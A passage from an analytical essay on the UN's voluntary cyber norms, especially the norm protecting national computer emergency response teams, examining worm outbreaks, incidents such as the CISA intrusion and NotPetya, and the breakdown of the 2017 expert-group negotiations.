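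Norm (i) is harder for A to satisfy. States should seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious tools, and A has just put one on thousands of foreign computers, where criminals can copy it. The 2021 guidance also covers preventing the "development" of such tools. One suggestion is to prohibit the exploitation of product flaws that could compromise critical infrastructure, which is about as close as the guidance comes to a rule against worms. But states merely "can consider" such a prohibition at the national level, and much of the surrounding advice concerns suppliers and their products. A would reply that the passage is about regulating companies and criminals.

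The attack on B is the clearest case under norm (f). A deliberately damaged an electricity company, which almost any government would call critical infrastructure. B must still show that the attack violated international law, but it has a strong argument if the attack caused a blackout in peacetime. C's position is weaker because A did not mean to hit its hospitals, although the 2021 experts named health care as an example of critical infrastructure. Norm (f) covers activity that "intentionally damages" infrastructure "or otherwise impairs" its operation, and C could argue that the second part does not require intent. Even then, C would have to show that A had breached a legal obligation, and lawyers could disagree about whether an accidental infection does so.

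Norm (k) applies to the attack on C's response team, and most of its conditions are clearly met. A conducted the operation itself, and the erased servers were harmed information systems belonging to another state's authorised national team. Only A's purpose is in doubt. A can say it was aiming at B, and C can answer that anyone who releases a randomly spreading worm knows it may reach responders. A's reading is closer to the norm's wording, but C would probably win more sympathy from other governments.

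Suppose A had programmed the worm to skip every address on a published list of response teams. The electricity company and the hospitals would have suffered the same damage, but A would have fully complied with norm (k), because the norm protects response teams and doesn't forbid states from releasing worms. Rules against releasing them are rare elsewhere too. When a working group of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting on internet policy, compared international agreements on cyber norms, the two least common elements both concerned restraint in developing and using cyber capabilities.

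Once the worm is loose, norm (c) applies mainly to states other than A. It covers governments that let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, and infected machines in B and C are now spreading the worm. When another country notifies them, B and C should take reasonable steps to stop this, although the 2021 experts did not expect them to monitor all activity on their networks. But the norm, as Weaver explains, applies only to an act that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its obligations. Investigators may need months to establish this, while the worm can spread in hours. In practice, response teams will ask each other to clean infected machines long before anyone has settled the legal question.

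C can also ask for help under norm (h), because the worm has hit its critical infrastructure. Other states should offer whatever assistance is reasonably available, but they need not guarantee success. C could ask A, which wrote the worm and may know how to stop it. A should respond to an appropriate request to curb malicious activity coming from its territory, but offering a fix would come close to admitting that it wrote the worm. The team that would normally coordinate help from abroad is also short of working servers. Losing those few servers could prolong the outage at every hospital, which is a good reason to give response teams special protection.

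### Whether the norms are too vague to use

To make a worm comply with norm (k), a programmer would need to know which addresses to avoid and which effects count as harm. The norm specifies neither, and in the example both A and C can cite it in their favour. Even sympathetic experts have found the text short on detail. In the preface to the UNODA commentary, which ICT4Peace reproduces, Tikk called the experts' guidance "brief and laconic". More than forty scholars and experts helped to draft the commentary, but Tikk did not claim that it was "exhaustive or even correct".

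Defenders reply that the norms are supposed to be broad. The Berlin think tank interface describes current norms and legal frameworks as "intentionally broad principles". Precision also has risks. Weaver reports that some governments are reluctant to single out types of critical infrastructure because attackers might take this as permission to hit everything else. An intelligence service could likewise use a precise definition of harm to work out exactly how far it may go. Global Partners Digital (2019) adds that work on norms has helped states reach a common understanding of commitments they already had.

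This reply is convincing for clear cases, such as deliberately wiping a national response team's servers, which plainly breaches the norm even without a definition. The reply is much less convincing for spying, private teams and worms that spread by accident, because reasonable governments could disagree about what the norm covers.

Broad rules can become clearer as people apply them to real events, but governments have to say which rule they think someone has broken. In the Australian consultation, Microsoft complained that governments often don't do this, even when they coordinate their public accusations. The Institute for International Cyber Stability wanted victims to explain publicly which of the eleven norms an attack had violated and whether it had also broken international law. If C accused A only of reckless behaviour, the accusation would not clarify whether norm (k) covers a stray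 worm that disables a response team.

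## Whether states keep the response-team norm

Governments do not announce most of their cyber operations, and the response teams they hit often don't disclose them, so it is hard to tell whether states are leaving each other's teams alone.

### Why silence proves little

The public learns that a state has attacked a response team only if the team notices the intruder and tells someone outside, investigators trace the intruder to a government, and somebody publishes the result. Intelligence services work hard to stay hidden and leave misleading traces. A response team may also be embarrassed to admit it failed to protect itself. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), which draws on interviews and surveys with twelve national teams, lists worry about reputational damage among the reasons teams within a single country distrust one another and share less about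 incidents.

To take invented numbers, suppose teams notice half of all attacks and disclose 30 per cent of those they notice, and investigators publicly tie 30 per cent of the disclosed cases to a state. The chance that any one attack leads to a public accusation is then $d = 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.045$. If the attacks are independent, the chance that none of $n$ attacks leads to an accusation is $(1-d)^n$, which is about 63 per cent for ten attacks. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the norm works and there was one attack in a decade, or that it fails and there were ten. A decade without a public accusation should raise that observer's confidence in the norm only from 50 to about 60 per cent.

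Even if the attacks are rare, the norm may not be the reason. A state gains little by knocking a foreign response team offline unless it is also attacking something else in that country. A spy who has got into the team's network has good reason to keep the network running. Nobody has a reliable count of attacks from before 2015, so we can't tell whether they have become rarer since.

Researchers had better data on another norm, against stealing business secrets for commercial gain, which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to in September 2015. *What It'll Take to Forge Peace in Cyberspace* (Maurer and Healey, 2017) cites figures from FireEye, a security company. FireEye saw about 65 intrusions a month by groups linked to China until the middle of 2014, and fewer than five a month by late 2015.

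It is hard to say what caused this apparent success. The decline began after the United States indicted Chinese military hackers in 2014, and it steepened in July 2015, when Washington had just prepared the legal authority for sanctions. Both changes came before the agreement. FireEye's analysts also thought that China had moved the hacking from freelancers to professional intelligence teams, whose work may be harder to spot. Maurer (2016), in *The New Norms*, points out that another security company, CrowdStrike, reported seeing no change by mid-October 2015.

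The same method would work worse for response teams. Thieves of business secrets have many thousands of companies to target, but Dominioni and Hinkel list only about 145 states with a national team. A fall in known attacks from two a year to one could easily be chance. In joint comments that APC published, civil society groups and the response teams' association FIRST have asked for independent monitoring of all eleven norms. Monitors could at least collect cases in one place and apply the same test to each, though they would still depend on victims to come forward.

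### The intrusion at CISA

In early 2024, intruders exploited flaws in products from the software company Ivanti to get into the network of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which also does the work of a national response team. CISA took two systems offline, and its spokesperson said in a statement quoted by SC Media that there was "no operational impact".

According to a source who spoke to The Record, one of the systems held information on how parts of America's infrastructure depend on one another, and the other held security plans from private chemical plants. CISA would not confirm which systems they were. It had itself warned on 29 February that attackers were exploiting flaws in Ivanti products.

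The case fits the norm badly. The norm applies only if a state carried out the intrusion or knowingly supported it, and it was unclear who was behind this one or whether they had taken any data, according to Dark Reading's *Ivanti Breach Prompts CISA to Take Systems Offline* (2024). The two systems also seem to have served CISA's work on infrastructure and chemical safety more than its incident response, so arguably they did not belong to a response team. The norm prohibits harming a team's systems, but CISA itself switched these off. If the intruders only copied files, they were spying, which the norm probably does not cover.

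With no culprit identified, the United States had no government to accuse of breaking the norm. Yet few American databases would be more useful to a foreign state planning an attack than one showing which infrastructure depends on which. An agency that runs a response team may hold secrets far more valuable to an attacker than the team's own servers, and norm (k) does little to protect those secrets.

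### Teams that work close to attackers

Most of the evidence on the norm's second sentence, about misusing response teams, concerns opportunities for misuse. Russia's Permanent Mission to the UN, in its March 2024 *Statement by Representative of the Russian Federation Ms. Irina Tyazhlova*, names the National Computer Incident Coordination Center as Russia's national response team. The centre belongs to the FSB, Russia's security service, and Western governments have accused other parts of the FSB of hacking foreign targets. The norm permits this arrangement, so a foreign company that reports a flaw to the centre has to trust that it will not pass the report to those other parts of the FSB.

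Russia's private sector raises a similar worry. Some Russian security firms directly support the government's offensive operations, according to CNA (2025), an American research organisation. CNA also writes that the FSB and the GRU (military intelligence) recruit at the annual conference of one large firm, Positive Technologies. Such firms defend customers and study malicious programs much as response teams do. But the second sentence of the norm covers only authorised teams, so a state can use a company for attacks without breaching that sentence.

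Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The ministry's platform passes the reports to CNCERT/CC, the national response team. The team therefore learns of many flaws before an update exists, when they are most useful to an attacker.

A response team needs early warnings of software flaws to do its job, so collecting them is not misuse. Passing them to hackers for use abroad arguably would be, but outsiders cannot see where each report goes. If hackers exploit a flaw soon after a company reports it, they may have found it independently. A good case would require a pattern across many flaws, and it would still rest on timing.

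### Markoff and the Ukrainian power grid

The best-known early test of the norms involved infrastructure rather than a response team. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the eleven norms, part of western Ukraine lost power. International security firms investigated and blamed malicious software that had disconnected electrical substations. Ukraine accused Russia on 5 January 2016, and Russia denied it. Maurer wrote that, if the accusation was true, this was the first known case of Russia successfully using such software against another country's critical infrastructure.

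Michele Markoff, who had negotiated the norms for the United States, nevertheless said that Russia had not broken them. Markoff argued at a Carnegie Endowment event that the norms apply in peacetime and that Russia and Ukraine were in a conflict. The only account of this is a short summary, Digital Watch's *US suggests UN GGE to focus on operationalisation of existing norms*, so the original argument may have been more qualified. In the same talk, Markoff called relations with Russia on cyber issues a bright spot and wanted the next expert group to focus on putting the agreed norms into practice. Markoff needed Russia's cooperation and so had a motive to avoid accusing it of breaking the deal within months of agreeing to it, though that doesn't make the legal reading wrong.

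Other American officials also described the norms in terms of peacetime. In Seoul, John Kerry presented the American proposals as a contribution to stability "in time of peace". Christopher Painter later compared response teams to "the hospital or the ambulances in peacetime" in The Cipher Brief's *Setting Global Rules in Cyberspace*.

But paragraph 13 contains no such limit, and not everyone accepts it. *'Drunken Party' Approach to US-Russia Cyber Stability* (RealClearWorld, 2021) said that Moscow seemed to have violated the spirit of the 2015 report. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that people sometimes describe the infrastructure norm as a peacetime rule and sometimes as one that applies in war too. Pascucci and Sanger (2022), in *Cyber Norms in the Context of Armed Conflict*, think the norms clearly apply in peacetime, but that events in Ukraine have raised doubts about whether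 they apply in war.

On Markoff's reading, the norms have never protected Ukraine from Russia, because the fighting in eastern Ukraine began in 2014, before the experts had agreed on them. Norm (k) would therefore not apply if Russian hackers wiped the servers of CERT-UA, Ukraine's national response team. Humanitarian law would give the team some protection, because it forbids attacks on civilian objects in war, but it has no special rule for response teams. Painter's comparison with ambulances fits poorly here, because the law protects ambulances in war, when soldiers are most likely to fire on them.

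The reading also leaves open who decides that a conflict exists. In 2015 Russia denied that its forces were fighting in Ukraine, yet under this reading the war there excused it from the norms. A government could support an insurgency in a neighboring country, deny it, and still claim that the norms had lapsed between the two countries. The norms would still protect other countries. If an attack on Ukraine spread to a response team in Poland, Russia could not use the war to justify the harm, though it could still call it an accident.

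### Suspensions and mistrust

Russia's war in Ukraine has hurt cooperation between response teams even where nobody attacked a team. On 28 February 2022, four days after the full-scale invasion began, the European network TF-CSIRT suspended RU-CERT, a team founded in 1998 that handles incidents across the Russian internet. RU-CERT had been an accredited member since 2005, and the network's directory still lists it as suspended.

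FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022. The Russian members included RU-CERT and the central bank's response centre, according to CovertAction Magazine, a partisan source that portrays FIRST as a tool of Washington. FIRST also suspended Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial response team of the security company Kaspersky. *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022), published by the team, objected that the decision called "the fundamental principle of trust" into question.

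The suspensions do not breach norm (k), because FIRST is a non-profit association, not a state, and suspending a team does not harm its computers. But they do weaken the contacts that teams rely on in an outbreak. A German team that finds ten thousand infected machines in Russia can still write to RU-CERT, but it can no longer count on a shared network and years of meetings to get a quick answer. Meanwhile, the infected machines go on attacking others. The case for suspension is that members share sensitive warnings, and a team whose government is at war may pass them to that government's hackers. That risk is real for a team inside a security service, but it is harder to see why it should apply equally to every team in two countries.

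In the autumn of 2019, export restrictions and sanctions had already forced FIRST, which is incorporated in North Carolina, to suspend "teams in good standing", according to its annual report (FIRST, 2020). The association has still grown, from over 530 teams in July 2020 to more than 820 by January 2026, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Its newer members include the response team of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Admitting a defence ministry's team while Russia's civilian teams remain suspended may be justified, but it will not persuade Moscow that FIRST is neutral.

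Governments have some channels of their own. According to a Russian account, PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, Washington and Moscow revived the line between their national response teams in 2021 and exchanged information about attacks. Russia invaded Ukraine the following February. The UN has also had a directory of contact points since 2024, in which Russia has registered its FSB centre. A team that finds a contact in the directory can still be refused help. Dominioni and Hinkel, whose interviews in 2025 included Russia's national team, found that some teams share information only in exchange for something, or respond to a request only once the incident is spreading among their own users. They also name links to the defence sector and diverging foreign policies as sources of distrust.

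Just Security reports that the United States has meanwhile left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which it helped found and which supports incident response in poorer countries. In places that have no team to protect, this withdrawal may matter more than the suspensions. By Dominioni and Hinkel's count, only 43 per cent of states in Oceania and 59 per cent in Africa have a national response team.

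### Empty words or grounds for blame

One criticism of the norms is that a dishonest government gives up nothing by agreeing to them. Maurer and Healey, who support the norms, concede that states may have agreed in 2015 because they expected to be able to deny any breach. A critic in The Cipher Brief fears that the norms might restrain only the United States. Spying tools and attack tools differ mainly in intent, the critic argues, so Russia could find American spyware on its networks and complain of a violation, and the State Department would then demand that American agencies comply. This objection is weaker for norm (k) than for a general rule against destructive attacks, because the United States gives up very little by leaving foreign response teams alone.

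Supporters accept that states may not obey the norm at first. The lead American negotiator told Maurer and Healey that governments can sign up "with no real penalty" until the norm becomes common practice, after which others may punish deviations whether or not a treaty exists. Maurer and Healey add that norms work better against a pattern of behaviour than against a single act, since a victim of repeated attacks can publicise the most glaring ones. They would count fewer attacks as a success, even if some continued.

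Governments can assign blame together. In February 2020 the United States, Britain, Australia and several European states condemned Russia for cyberattacks on Georgia the previous October, which the Carnegie Endowment (2020) treated as a rare event. Days later, Liesyl Franz of the State Department said such accusations were part of a deliberate effort to set a framework for how states behave, MeriTalk reported. Painter thought governments had become better at naming culprits, as they did over the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, but not at punishing them, and that doing nothing creates "a norm of inaction". By comparison, after the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain concluded who was responsible within four days and assembled a coalition within a week and a half.

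Russia objects to the practice of publicly blaming states. In the 2024 statement, it insisted that confidence-building measures must not be used for "biased political assessments of States' actions and intentions" followed by sanctions. Russia (2022) had likewise rejected "groundless attribution" and proposed cooperation between experts instead. Yet according to the 2015 report, which Russia accepted, norms allow the international community to assess the activities and intentions of states. If a state accepts a norm but rejects every public judgement based on it, the norm can do little more than guide that state's own decisions.

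In principle, norm (k) provides grounds for blame, because a government that wiped a foreign team's servers could not easily say it had never agreed to leave them alone. But no government publicly accused another of breaking the norm in any of the incidents described here. The intruder at CISA is unknown, the attack that cut power in Ukraine did not hit a response team, and the worries about Russian and Chinese teams rest on how those teams are organised. To give the norm some force, a victim would need a destructive attack on an authorised team, evidence it was willing to publish, and allies prepared to cite norm (k) and punish the attacker. If those allies share Markoff's reading, the attack would also have to take place between countries at peace.

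## Worm outbreaks and UN negotiations set side by side

The table lists nine well-known worm outbreaks, each with the next step in the UN process that produced the norms. If governments agreed on the norms because worms had frightened them, large outbreaks should be followed by new UN initiatives or by agreements that diplomats had previously failed to reach.

| Outbreak | Scale | Immediate institutional result | Next UN step |
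|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, November 1988 | About 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | First response team, at Carnegie Mellon | Russia's draft resolution, September 1998 |
| WANK, October 1989 | Computers on NASA's network and linked research networks | FIRST, the association of response teams, in 1990 | Russia's draft resolution, September 1998 |
| ILOVEYOU, May 2000 | Millions of computers | The Philippines, where the suspect lived, passes a law on computer crime | Annual resolution, late 2000 |
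| Code Red, July 2001 | About 359,000 computers in 14 hours | Joint warning by Microsoft, US agencies and response teams | Russia proposes a first GGE, by 2002 |
| Slammer, January 2003 | About 75,000 computers, most within ten minutes | South Korea opens a national cyber security centre in 2004 | First GGE, 2004–05, ends without a report |
| Conficker, November 2008 | Several million computers | Microsoft and internet registries form a working group | Second GGE begins, November 2009 |
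| Stuxnet, found June 2010 | About 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran | Software updates and warnings to industry | Second GGE agrees on a report, July 2010 |
| WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | Computers in 150 countries | Emergency updates, even for old versions of Windows | Fifth GGE breaks down, 23 June 2017 |
| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | Global companies, with losses possibly in the billions of dollars | Joint public blaming of Russia, February 2018 | Attempt to rescue the fifth GGE fails, summer 2017 |

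ILOVEYOU is a borderline case of a worm because it mailed itself to everyone in a victim's address book but ran only when a recipient opened the attachment.

The last column makes the outbreaks and UN steps look more closely connected than they are. The General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject every year from 1998, so some UN step was bound to follow any later outbreak within about a year. The dates are evidence of a connection only if an outbreak changed what diplomats did.

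### Many worms, little diplomacy

Russia proposed its draft resolution ten years after the Morris worm and had other reasons for doing so. In *Parabasis*, Tikk and Kerttunen (2023) conclude that Russia wanted to offset the lead in military information technology that the United States had shown in the 1991 Gulf War, and to keep control of information at home, a concern they connect with the wars in Chechnya. Russia took its early vocabulary from American military doctrine of the mid-1990s.

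The early 2000s are a better test of whether worms could push diplomats into an agreement. Code Red and Slammer spread faster than any worm before them, and two more large worms, Blaster and Sasser, followed by May 2004. The first expert group met in 2004 and 2005 but produced no agreement. Tiirmaa-Klaar writes that before 2007 most senior politicians and diplomats knew little about cyber threats and left the subject to IT departments.

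The outbreaks led to new institutions for engineers. Response teams founded FIRST because they had struggled to coordinate during the WANK outbreak. The Conficker group tried to block the domain names that infected machines contacted for instructions. These groups handled outbreaks well enough that foreign ministries had little reason to get involved.

### What the expert reports mention

None of the three reports that expert groups agreed on between 2010 and 2015 mentions worms. In the UN General Assembly's 2010 report, the experts wrote that many malicious tools come from "criminals and hackers" and that states were reportedly developing their own for war and intelligence. The 2013 report gives "bot-nets", or networks of hijacked computers, as an example of a sophisticated malicious tool. The 2015 report omits that example, although it describes attacks on critical infrastructure as among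 the most harmful.

The omission of worms from the reports is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the reports do not name any incident, including the attacks on Estonia and Georgia that diplomats say mattered most. Naming one would have meant accusing a government whose expert could block the report. But the experts could have mentioned worms as a type of threat without accusing anyone, as they did with bot-nets.

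Stuxnet may have influenced the 2013 report. It came too late to shape the 2010 report, because the second group held its last session from 12 to 16 July 2010, the week when the press began to report on the worm, and researchers worked out its target only that autumn. The 2010 report does not mention industrial control systems, the kind of equipment Stuxnet attacked. The 2013 report mentions them twice, once in a warning about new possibilities for disruption and once in a suggestion for guidelines against disruptions "perpetrated by non-State actors". That suggestion fits Stuxnet poorly, since researchers and reporters attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. The experts recommended nothing that would have restrained the states behind it.

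### Estonia and Georgia

Tiirmaa-Klaar credits two attacks that did not involve worms with getting diplomats' attention. In spring 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded its government websites, news outlets and online banks with traffic for three weeks. Estonia at times had to limit its connections to the outside world to keep online services usable inside the country. The attackers did not attack electricity, transport or military networks. During Russia's short war with Georgia in August 2008, similar floods of traffic hit Georgian media and government sites, and hackers defaced some of them.

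Attackers usually send such floods from bot-nets, and worms are one way to build a bot-net, so worms may have contributed indirectly. But governments were not alarmed by the worms. According to Tiirmaa-Klaar, the attack on Estonia was new because someone used a large cyberattack to punish a country for a political decision. After the attacks on Georgia, policymakers began looking for forums to discuss what states should be allowed to do.

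This account is plausible even though Slammer affected far more countries. A worm that hits victims at random and has no known author looks like an accident or a crime. The attacks on Estonia had one victim, an obvious political motive and another state as the suspect, so diplomats could recognise them as a dispute between states.

Still, the attacks on Estonia cannot explain why the second expert group existed. Tiirmaa-Klaar notes that Russia proposed the resolution for it in 2006, before the attacks, and Tikk and Kerttunen date the text to 6 January that year. The attacks could only have influenced how the experts behaved once they met in November 2009. By then Estonia had a seat, which it lacked in the first group. Tikk and Kerttunen write that the second group agreed unanimously that the subject needed to be addressed in the UN's disarmament committee. However, Tiirmaa-Klaar and Tikk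 are both Estonian and may give their own country's crisis more weight than others would.

The United States voted against Russia's annual resolution from 2005 to 2008, then stopped opposing it in 2009, after Barack Obama took office. An American objection would have blocked the 2010 report, so this change in policy may have mattered as much to the report as any event in Tallinn.

### WannaCry and the fifth expert group

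The fifth expert group started in 2016 with high hopes. At least sixty countries competed for the twenty seats not reserved for permanent members of the Security Council, according to Tikk and Kerttunen. The members expected to explain how states should carry out the eleven norms and, as the General Assembly had asked, how international law applies.

WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017, about six weeks before the group was due to finish. The worm encrypted victims' files, demanded a ransom, and spread through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and exploited in secret. Microsoft had released an update to fix the flaw in March, and hackers had published the agency's tool for exploiting it in April, but many computer owners had still not installed the update. The worm reached 150 countries and, as Segal wrote in *The Development of Cyber Norms at the United Nations Ends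 in Deadlock*, "hobbled" Britain's National Health Service. Hospitals turned patients away. *No Meeting of Minds in Munich Over Cyberattacks* (Maurer, 2018) called this the first time malicious software had put lives at risk.

WannaCry may have affected the draft. Sukumar (2017), in *The UN GGE Failed. Is International Law in Cyberspace Doomed As Well?*, writes that the experts agreed on steps to prevent the spread of malicious tools "in the wake of increasing ransomware" and attacks through unknown flaws. Two negotiators confirmed what the group had agreed before it deadlocked. The experts had also settled what it means for a state to "knowingly" let others use its territory, and they wanted to stop companies from attacking third parties online. But in 2015 states had already accepted a norm against the spread of malicious tools, so WannaCry would at most have added detail to it.

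Most of the countries WannaCry hit had never taken part in the negotiations. Delerue's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* counts only 38 states that had ever had an expert in any of the five groups, so more than a hundred of the countries hit had never had one.

### The dispute over paragraph 34

The group's negotiations broke down over paragraph 34 of its draft report, which dealt with self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, countermeasures, and humanitarian law (the law of war). If a foreign military's worm crippled a state's hospitals, for example, that state might break into the attacker's servers as a countermeasure, even if the damage fell short of an armed attack.

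In 2015 the experts had avoided direct statements on all three. They recalled that the Charter applies in its entirety, which implies the right of self-defence. They also noted the principles of "humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction" without naming their source, the law of war. According to The Cipher Brief, that group almost failed over the same subject, and it nearly included language on countermeasures but ran out of time.

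The United States wanted to state explicitly what the 2015 report had only implied. On the last day, 23 June 2017, Markoff (2017) argued in *Explanation of Position* that clear statements would reduce the risk of conflict because states would know how others may and may not respond to an attack. In Markoff's view, a report that discussed peaceful settlement but left out lawful responses would neither deter attackers nor remind victims that the law limits their responses. Markoff concluded that governments unwilling to affirm these rules believed they could act online "with no limits or constraints".

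Cuba gave nearly the opposite interpretation. The same day, Rodríguez (2017) said in *Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba, at the Final Session* that paragraph 34 would turn cyberspace into "a theater of military operations". He argued that it would legitimise sanctions and even military action by states "claiming to be victims", and that it treated malicious use of technology as equivalent to an armed attack. Cuba also refused to accept that humanitarian law applied, arguing that this would legitimise war online. It wanted negotiations on a binding agreement and a working group open to every UN member.

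The Cuban position is legally weak. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) points out that few cyber operations would amount to an armed attack, and that humanitarian law governs the conduct of a war without making the war legal. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country also breaks the law, even if its mistake was reasonable. But these points do little to reassure a small state that a powerful one has wrongly accused, because Cuba could not check American evidence and no court would automatically hear the case.

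Russia and China reportedly objected as well, though China never published its position. *Back to Square One*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, reports that the Russian negotiator Andrey Krutskikh thought states needed reliable ways to attribute attacks before anyone approved self-defence and countermeasures. Yet he had also proposed treating cyberattacks as armed attacks so that states could respond under the Charter. According to The Cipher Brief, both governments feared the United States would use the text to justify retaliation. Chinese officials also said privately that they were reluctant to commit to rules while their cyber capabilities trailed America's.

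The law of war was the part of the dispute most relevant to worms. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between military targets and civilians, which a worm that picks addresses at random cannot do. Sukumar suspects that countries building up their cyber forces resisted the reference to this law because it might rule out weapons with unintended effects on civilian networks. The disputed text would have restated existing law without banning worms, but states that accepted it would have found it harder to defend releasing one during a war.

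### NotPetya and the failed rescue

The group's last scheduled day ended without agreement, but its chair, Karsten Geier of Germany, kept trying to reach one. NotPetya struck four days later, on 27 June. It spread from Ukraine through a corrupted update to accounting software and looked like ransomware, but paying did not recover the files. Maurer writes that the drug company Merck and the shipping company Maersk each lost about $300 million.

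The United Nations' *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017) records Geier's October briefing to the General Assembly's First Committee on the attempt to save the report. At the request of the UN's disarmament chief, Geier had spent weeks trying to save it and had proposed an extra informal meeting with terms for a compromise. An "overwhelming majority" of the experts could accept the proposal, but not all. The Cipher Brief reports that a revised text circulated in July, and CCDCOE dates the final failure to 17 July.

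The experts who refused therefore did so after one of the most damaging worms in history had already struck. This is the best evidence that a large outbreak does not by itself produce agreement. The test is imperfect, because many people already suspected Russia of releasing NotPetya, and a government facing that accusation had a new reason to reject language on countermeasures. WannaCry had used an American tool, which did little to encourage Washington to propose stricter rules on keeping software flaws secret.

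Neither Markoff nor Rodríguez mentioned WannaCry on 23 June. Geier, speaking in October, said that malicious incidents were continuing "unabated" but named neither worm.

### Obstruction or irreconcilable positions

Grigsby (2017), in *The Year in Review*, describes two competing explanations of the breakdown. The first is that the experts had agreed on about 95 per cent of the report and would have finished it if Cuba had not refused at the last moment. The second is that the United States, Russia and China see conflict in cyberspace so differently that the talks were bound to fail.

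Some evidence supports blaming a few late objectors. Markoff complained of "a few participants" who would not seriously engage with the legal questions, and Geier found that most experts could accept a compromise. Sukumar calls the controversy "manufactured", because earlier groups had already agreed that the Charter applies online and no country seemed to deny the right of self-defence against an armed attack. On this view, both sides gave up useful agreements over a paragraph that would have changed little.

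But the United States was also dissatisfied with the draft. Markoff said that it "insufficiently addresses" self-defence, countermeasures and the law of war, while Cuba found the draft's language on these subjects unacceptable, so no small edit could have satisfied both. Tikk and Kerttunen add that the dispute reflects two coherent readings of the Charter. Russia and China treat the ban on force as absolute online, so they think discussing lawful force invites its use. Western governments reply that a ban means little unless victims may defend themselves, though Tikk and Kerttunen think this argument is suspect because countries such as the United States and Britain are interested in conducting cyber operations.

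The irreconcilable positions are the better explanation. The same disagreement had nearly prevented the 2015 report, long before Cuba's refusal, and relations between the United States and Russia had since worsened over Russian interference in the 2016 American election. Agreement on 95 per cent of a text means little if the great powers care most about the rest. The format made agreement harder. The EUISS, the EU's security research institute, blames the group's expanding membership, its format and the timing. Geier wondered whether 25 experts were too many for an informal exchange and too few to represent the UN. The group also disagreed about what should come next, and Rodríguez said it had run out of time to discuss in depth Cuba's proposal for an open working group.

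### Blame, charges and sanctions

Governments did respond to the two worms, but they did so by punishing those they held responsible.

| Response | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Joint public attribution | 19 December 2017: the United States blames North Korea, joined by Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand | 15 February 2018: Britain, the United States, Denmark and others blame Russia |
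| US sanctions | 6 September 2018: a North Korean programmer and a front company | 15 March 2018: Russian intelligence agencies and officers |
| US criminal charges | 6 September 2018: the same programmer; two more North Koreans in February 2021 | 19 October 2020: six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence |
| EU sanctions | 30 July 2020: the front company | 30 July 2020: a GRU unit |

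The joint accusations took more than seven months in both cases, although Ukraine had blamed Russia for NotPetya within days and a British minister had blamed North Korea for WannaCry in October 2017. EU sanctions took more than three years, partly because the EU had no sanctions regime for cyberattacks until May 2019. The 2020 sanctions were the first under that regime. On 19 June 2017, five weeks after WannaCry, EU governments had agreed to develop a joint diplomatic response to such attacks, but they had been working on the idea since before the worm appeared. The people charged were in North Korea and Russia, out of reach of American courts.

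Both the worms and the breakdown at the UN contributed to this response. A week after the group's last session, Segal saw signs that the White House would spend less effort on building norms with adversaries and more on working with friendly governments to expose and punish bad behaviour. The Cipher Brief recommended a formal group of like-minded countries that would agree in advance to impose consequences for breaking the 2013 and 2015 norms. Maurer thought the joint accusation over NotPetya showed that debates about rules had "taken a back seat" to holding attackers to account.

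The accusations did little to clarify the norms. The White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate", a criticism of how the worm spread, but none of the eleven norms forbids reckless or indiscriminate attacks as such. Other states could infer that causing billions of dollars of damage in allied countries would draw similar accusations, but they could infer much less about whether releasing a worm that stayed inside its intended target would do so.

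### How much the outbreaks explain

If the worms in the table had never happened, Russia would probably still have gone to the UN in 1998, because its reasons were military and political. The attacks on Estonia and Georgia would still have alarmed diplomats, and the United States would still have had reason to propose protecting critical infrastructure. Worms contributed most clearly to the norm on response teams. The Morris worm led to the first team, and the WANK worm led teams to organise internationally. Without outbreaks, there might have been fewer teams to protect and less reason to protect them. Even so, the norm took more than 25 years to appear in a UN text.

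Relations between the major powers match the record of the negotiations better than worm outbreaks do. Tiirmaa-Klaar finds that expert groups reached consensus when tensions were fairly low or when the leading states shared an interest in a deal. Skilled chairs and quiet diplomacy outside the meetings also helped. This pattern rests on a handful of groups, and the 2015 consensus fits it less well, because Russia and the United States were already at odds over Ukraine. The groups also met in private, so an expert may have changed position because of a worm without any public record of it.

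The sequence of dates is therefore weak evidence that outbreaks led to norms. Outbreaks may have added to general alarm, but there is no good evidence that any of them produced a particular norm. In 2017 a report that most of the experts were ready to accept still failed, despite two of the worst outbreaks that year. Maurer feared in 2018 that only a major incident would force governments to act together. NotPetya was a major incident by most standards, so if Maurer is right, it would take a considerably worse one.

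## How the norms became universal and stayed voluntary, 2018–2026

### Rival resolutions in 2018

The breakdown of 2017 left the UN without a working forum on cyber security between states. In late 2018, Russia and the United States each proposed one, and the General Assembly accepted both.

Russia's resolution, 73/27, created an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that every member state could join, much as Cuba had suggested the year before. The American resolution, 73/266, created a sixth expert group with 25 members and invited them to submit national statements on how international law applies online. The Assembly adopted the Russian text by 119 votes to 46 and the American one by 138 to 12.

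The two governments also disagreed about the norms themselves. Russia's resolution set out its own list of thirteen rules, norms and principles, which kept the response-team norm and most of the others. But it rearranged the 2015 text and added points from elsewhere in the experts' report, such as the demand that states substantiate their accusations. The working group's mandate also let it change these rules or add to them. Western governments regarded the 2015 list as settled and preferred a small group that would explain it.

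Given the vote totals and the UN's 193 members, at least 64 governments must have voted for both resolutions. This made sense for a country that had never had an expert in the talks, because the open group gave it a seat and the expert group might still produce useful detail. Neither sponsor gave way, so two groups worked on nearly the same questions from 2019 to 2021. Russia and the United States sat in both and could block either report, which reduced the risk of contradictory answers.

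### Every state gets a say

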